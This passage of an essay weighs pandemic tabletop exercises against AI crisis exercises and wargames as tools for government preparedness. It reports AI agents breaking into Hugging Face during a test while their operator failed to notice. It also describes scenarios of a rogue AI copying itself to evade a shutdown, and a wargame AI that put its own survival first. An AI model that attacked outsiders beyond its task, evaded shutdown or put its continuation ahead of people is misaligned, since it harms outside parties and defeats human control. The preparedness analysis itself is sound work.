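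RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session in each country. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an advanced AI model built with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

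The players lost time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. An official can learn about these problems from a briefing paper, but they are probably harder to ignore after an hour spent stuck on them. Each country held only one session, so differences between the three governments could easily be due to who took part.

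#### Who should be at the table

Event 201 is a better model than these exercises in one respect, which is that nearly half of its players worked for companies. The board could hear from an airline or a drug maker how it would respond to a pandemic. The Robot Insurgency players repeatedly found that they depended on private firms, but the report lists only government officials and researchers among them. The Munich exercise had a few company players, but none came from a developer of leading AI models. A closer copy of Event 201 would include executives from those developers alongside the officials who might have to order a shutdown.

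Event 201 also brought together a senior Chinese health official and a former deputy director of the CIA. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, recommends that rivals hold joint exercises, for instance through unofficial diplomacy, because these can help each side understand the other's intentions. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, the players wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI and thought a private channel set up before the crisis would help.

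### The Hugging Face break-in as a partial test

In July 2026, nine months after RAND published the Robot Insurgency report, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test for which researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, the attack took hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. OpenAI reportedly didn't notice what its agents were doing until after someone had alerted the FBI.

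In RAND's scenario too, AI agents attacked outside systems without being told to, and the people who needed to know did not realise at first what was happening. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, told Axios that organisations should be able to spot an AI in their networks and shut it down fast, much as RAND's players had asked.

But the real event was far smaller. The fictional attack killed 26 people, disrupted services across the United States and spread to computer systems worldwide. The real agents belonged to a known developer and broke into one outside company, with no reported deaths. The US government did not have to decide whether to confront China or ask for its help.

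The break-in therefore supports the scenario's premise that AI agents can attack outsiders before their operators notice, but it is little evidence of how a government would handle a national emergency. The resemblance between the scenario and the break-in is also weak evidence of foresight, as it was with Event 201 and COVID-19, because RAND was already using nine scenarios in 2025. A better test of the format would be whether officials who had played Robot Insurgency responded to the break-in faster or more sensibly than those who hadn't.

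## The case for Event 201 as a warning, and where the two views part

People who treat Event 201 as a warning point to how little changed after it. In October 2019 the organisers described a coronavirus pandemic to an invited audience and a public livestream, including rumours and shortages of masks and ventilators. Within months the rumours and shortages were real, and governments were hardly better prepared than before. They worry that officials and executives will likewise attend a gripping AI exercise, agree that the threat is serious and go back to work as usual. A successful exercise could even make things worse if participants feel that they have now prepared.

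Those who would copy Event 201 accept that the world was unready in 2020. The two sides disagree about whether exercises lead to action, how many scenarios designers need, whether talking is enough and how much of an exercise should be public.

### Do exercises lead to action?

Event 201 is a poor test of this because the first reports from Wuhan came only about ten weeks later, too soon for any government to have built a vaccine factory.

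Crimson Contagion is a fairer test. The US health department ran it in stages from January to August 2019, with other federal agencies, twelve states and private organisations. It was a functional exercise that began 47 days after the scenario's first American case. In the scenario, 7.7 million people needed hospital treatment and 586,000 died.

The department's draft report, dated October 2019, listed what had gone wrong. Officials were unsure whether the health department, FEMA or the Department of Homeland Security would lead the response. States struggled to request supplies because there was no standard procedure. American factories could not make enough protective equipment or ventilators, and the government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic.

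The same problems appeared in early 2020. In March the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, and states bid against one another for masks and ventilators. Five months was too little time to build factories, and only Congress could have supplied the money. But it was enough time to decide who was in charge and to write a standard request form. Crimson Contagion shows that officials can fail to fix even the easy problems after an exercise has correctly identified them.

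British officials had far longer to prepare, having rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice in February 2016, almost four years before COVID-19. The exercise's report raised protective equipment, travel restrictions and contact tracing, and all three became problems in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The best counterexample comes from AI, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise in June 2024 about a cyberattack on an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and that CISA promised a playbook by the end of the year. CISA held a second exercise and published the playbook in January 2025, only about two weeks late. According to CISA, around 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The playbook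 describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with it.

This exercise led to a published plan within seven months, while Event 201 has no comparable documented result. The plan had a named owner and a deadline. Before the first exercise, CISA had already decided to write the plan, so the players were helping with work already under way.

The plan has been hard to sustain. In July 2025 a support contract lapsed at the CISA unit responsible for the playbook, and the number of contractors there fell from more than 100 to 10, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the whole agency has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, though its acting director has since announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Geller (2026),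 in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the task force did not include CISA. Much of what the first exercise taught is lost when staff leave. Clayton Romans, an official in the playbook unit, had said that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at each company, and helped companies learn whom to contact in government.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason for doubt in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and on tougher bank rules after the 2007–08 financial crisis. In both cases experts had long understood the risk, but political resistance gave way only after a visible failure. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the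 same with AI, since the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

This argument supports the warning only in part. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that governments respond best after a crisis when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They therefore want treaties drafted in advance and AI safety institutes given a formal role in emergencies. An exercise could help produce such drafts, even if nobody adopts them until something goes wrong. The historical cases are also biased, because a disaster that foresight prevented leaves little for historians to study.

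In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for AI companies. It covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include preparing staff, monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The order of events fits the Chatham House argument but doesn't by itself show that the break-in prompted the document.

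Organisers could make this dispute easier to resolve by giving each gap an owner and a deadline, then testing the same gaps a year later. A more direct check for the CISA playbook is whether anyone used it during the break-in.

### One script or many?

Event 201's players went through a single script once. The designers had left out a vaccine and new variants, so nobody had to plan for either. A second scenario might have raised both problems, but it would have taken another morning from fifteen busy people.

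*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) proposes a way to prepare for many scenarios without deciding which is most likely. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues think ranking will work even worse for AI, because experts disagree widely about what is coming and when.

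Their method starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AIxBio and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyberattacks these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three dimensions give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would fit the combination in which nobody intended the harm, only a few actors had the capability and the AI acted without human approval.

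They then list 65 capabilities that a government might need. Each is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. Raters consider every capability in every scenario and answer up to five questions:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the capability meet a need in this scenario? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
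| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do to others? | 1 to 3 |

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. A government that wanted only measures that could turn a crisis around would require a 3 for effectiveness.

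In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that required a 3 for effectiveness, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

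Mengesha and colleagues describe these rankings as illustrative. Their full table would pair 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, and one person answering all five questions for each of the 1,820 pairs would make 9,100 judgements. The method also identifies only the capabilities governments would need. It assumes a generally competent state and does not assess whether a particular government has them.

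Having more scenarios doesn't help much if they are too alike. The US government once used 15 planning scenarios to list the capabilities it needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues choose their dimensions in advance to make this kind of bias visible, but a team that chose different dimensions would get different scenarios.

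Repeated games offer a different kind of variety. In Intelligence Rising, a wargame in the strict sense, players run governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

Some storylines recurred. Players often stole model weights or secret algorithms, and companies stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to cooperate, but players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. The facilitators came to think that policymakers need proposals that would work in many different futures.

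The evidence for these patterns is the memory of three senior facilitators, whom an outside specialist questioned in a structured way. The game's rules may also have produced some of the patterns. Its designers set up a race between countries and companies, so we would expect players to race. A pattern that recurs in 43 games is therefore good evidence of how the game works, but weaker evidence of what would happen in the real world.

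Two games run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on which government is assumed to be cautious. According to someone who played in both, the humans won easily in the first game, where an unusually cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development. In the second, China was the cautious power and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and had nothing to offer an American government that led the race and would not compromise. It also had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

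The reversal is striking, but each kind of game was played only once. The AI's goals can also vary between games. Adler, who played the AI in another of the group's games, rolled dice to set its values and got an AI that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Someone involved in the second game thought China could have played more boldly. Organisers would have to replay the game many times with the same AI goals, changing only which country is cautious, to learn how much that choice matters.

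A single script could still be useful. If a complete set of ratings by outside experts still ranked the same few capabilities highest, one well-chosen scenario could rehearse most of them. The pilot results suggest otherwise, since scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did from one another. For now, it is safer to run several short exercises that differ in deliberate ways, an approach closer to RAND's practice than to Event 201's.

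### Is discussion enough?

Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, thinks pandemic planners spent too much time talking and not enough practising. She told Stern that many failings during COVID-19 arose because "we didn't functionally exercise enough of the capacities that we supposedly had".

The faulty American test kits of February 2020 support Nuzzo's case. Leaders can agree in a discussion to send out tests, but only a laboratory that tries to use one will discover that it doesn't work. Crimson Contagion also supports her case, because its officials found specific faults in how states requested supplies. But the government did not fix those faults in time, so the usefulness of a functional exercise also depends on what people do afterwards.

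Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, has a different complaint. He told Stern that too many exercises are designed to avoid demoralising participants, who should instead be "exercising to the point of failure". That means making the exercise harder until the plan fails, so that its owners can see where.

Event 201 did not exercise its players to the point of failure, because its organisers had scripted the disaster in advance. To do that, a designer has to test the players' plan against the problem. In an AI exercise, for instance, the players might order a data centre to disconnect a rogue system and then learn that it had already copied itself elsewhere.

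Nuzzo warns against taking this too far, because people who feel overwhelmed stop taking part. Nuzzo compares the exercises to weight training, in which people start with less than they eventually hope to lift. A tabletop exercise is a sensible start for a government that has never rehearsed an AI emergency, since a minister who fails badly the first time may not take part again.

Parts of an AI response would be fairly easy to practise for real. An agency could call a company's emergency contact at three in the morning, or ask a cloud provider to isolate a test system and time the result. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before agents resume work, and a company could drill both. Other parts are much harder. Nobody can shut down a country's commercial data centres for practice, and releasing a hostile agent to see whether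 defenders catch it would be reckless; the Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

Discussion and practice also serve different purposes. A drill can show whether a shutdown order works, but not whether a president should give one when the evidence is unclear. An agency could measure what discussion misses by holding a tabletop exercise on a plan, recording every weakness the players notice, and then running a functional exercise on the same plan. If the functional exercise revealed only a few small additional faults, the case for relying on discussion would be much stronger.

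### Open or closed?

The hosts of Event 201 made the exercise unusually public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020) directed readers to recordings of it and to the full recommendations, so anyone could check what the players had said and how the scenario differed from COVID-19.

Holding the exercise in public also gave people material for false claims. As COVID-19 spread, people alleged online that the organisers had planned the pandemic or known it was coming. Many of the claims centred on Bill Gates, whose foundation had co-hosted the exercise and pays for vaccines. The main evidence offered was the date and the choice of a coronavirus, and both have ordinary explanations. The organisers also livestreamed the exercise, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been plotting a pandemic.

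The Center said in its January 2020 statement that the exercise was not a prediction, but the claims continued. The hosts' call for media companies to suppress false messages probably did not reassure people who already suspected a plot.

Something similar happened after an exercise that NTI and the Munich Security Conference held in March 2021, four years before their AIxBio exercise. In the scenario, an outbreak of an engineered monkeypox virus began in May 2022. By coincidence, real monkeypox, now called mpox, began to spread widely that same month, and people again accused the organisers of planning the outbreak. NTI replied that experts had known about the risk for years and that it had seen no convincing evidence that anyone had engineered the real virus.

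Exercise Alice shows the drawback of keeping an exercise secret. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, proposed and opened the one-day tabletop exercise. Most of the players were officials from Public Health England, the health department and the National Health Service. The government withheld the details, citing national security, and released a partly redacted report only in October 2021. Almost nobody knew about Alice, so it caused no conspiracy theory in 2020, but this also meant that no journalist or opposition politician could ask before the pandemic what the government had done about protective equipment or contact tracing.

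The record doesn't show whether secrecy caused the inaction. Event 201 was public, and its recommendations also went largely unfulfilled, though there was far less time to carry them out. Publication gives outsiders the chance to press for change but doesn't ensure that they will.

The AI companies hold their own exercises mostly in private. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

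Curi describes planning that is mainly about politics. The executives expected the public to revolt and Democrats in Congress to try to shut AI down. They saw no chance of passing regulation now, but they focused on educating members of Congress because they wanted to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for the same opportunity to pass laws after a disaster, and the companies may be readier for it than the governments are.

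AI companies have more reason than the Johns Hopkins Center to fear publicity, because they build the kind of system that causes the disaster in their scenarios. The Center had no virus to release. If a company rehearsed an attack by its own agents and a similar attack then happened, critics could reasonably ask what it had known and why it had carried on. That risk gives the company a motive to keep secret the findings that everyone else has reason to want.

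Organisers can publish part of an exercise without livestreaming all of it. CISA kept the details of its simulated attack private but published the playbook, and Smith and colleagues published an after-action report on RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions. A company could likewise withhold its players' remarks and any technical weakness an attacker might exploit, but disclose the gaps that affect other people, such as the lack of a government contact or a shutdown procedure that took too long. If publishing those gaps would also be dangerous, it could give the report to a regulator with the authority to check that someone had fixed them.
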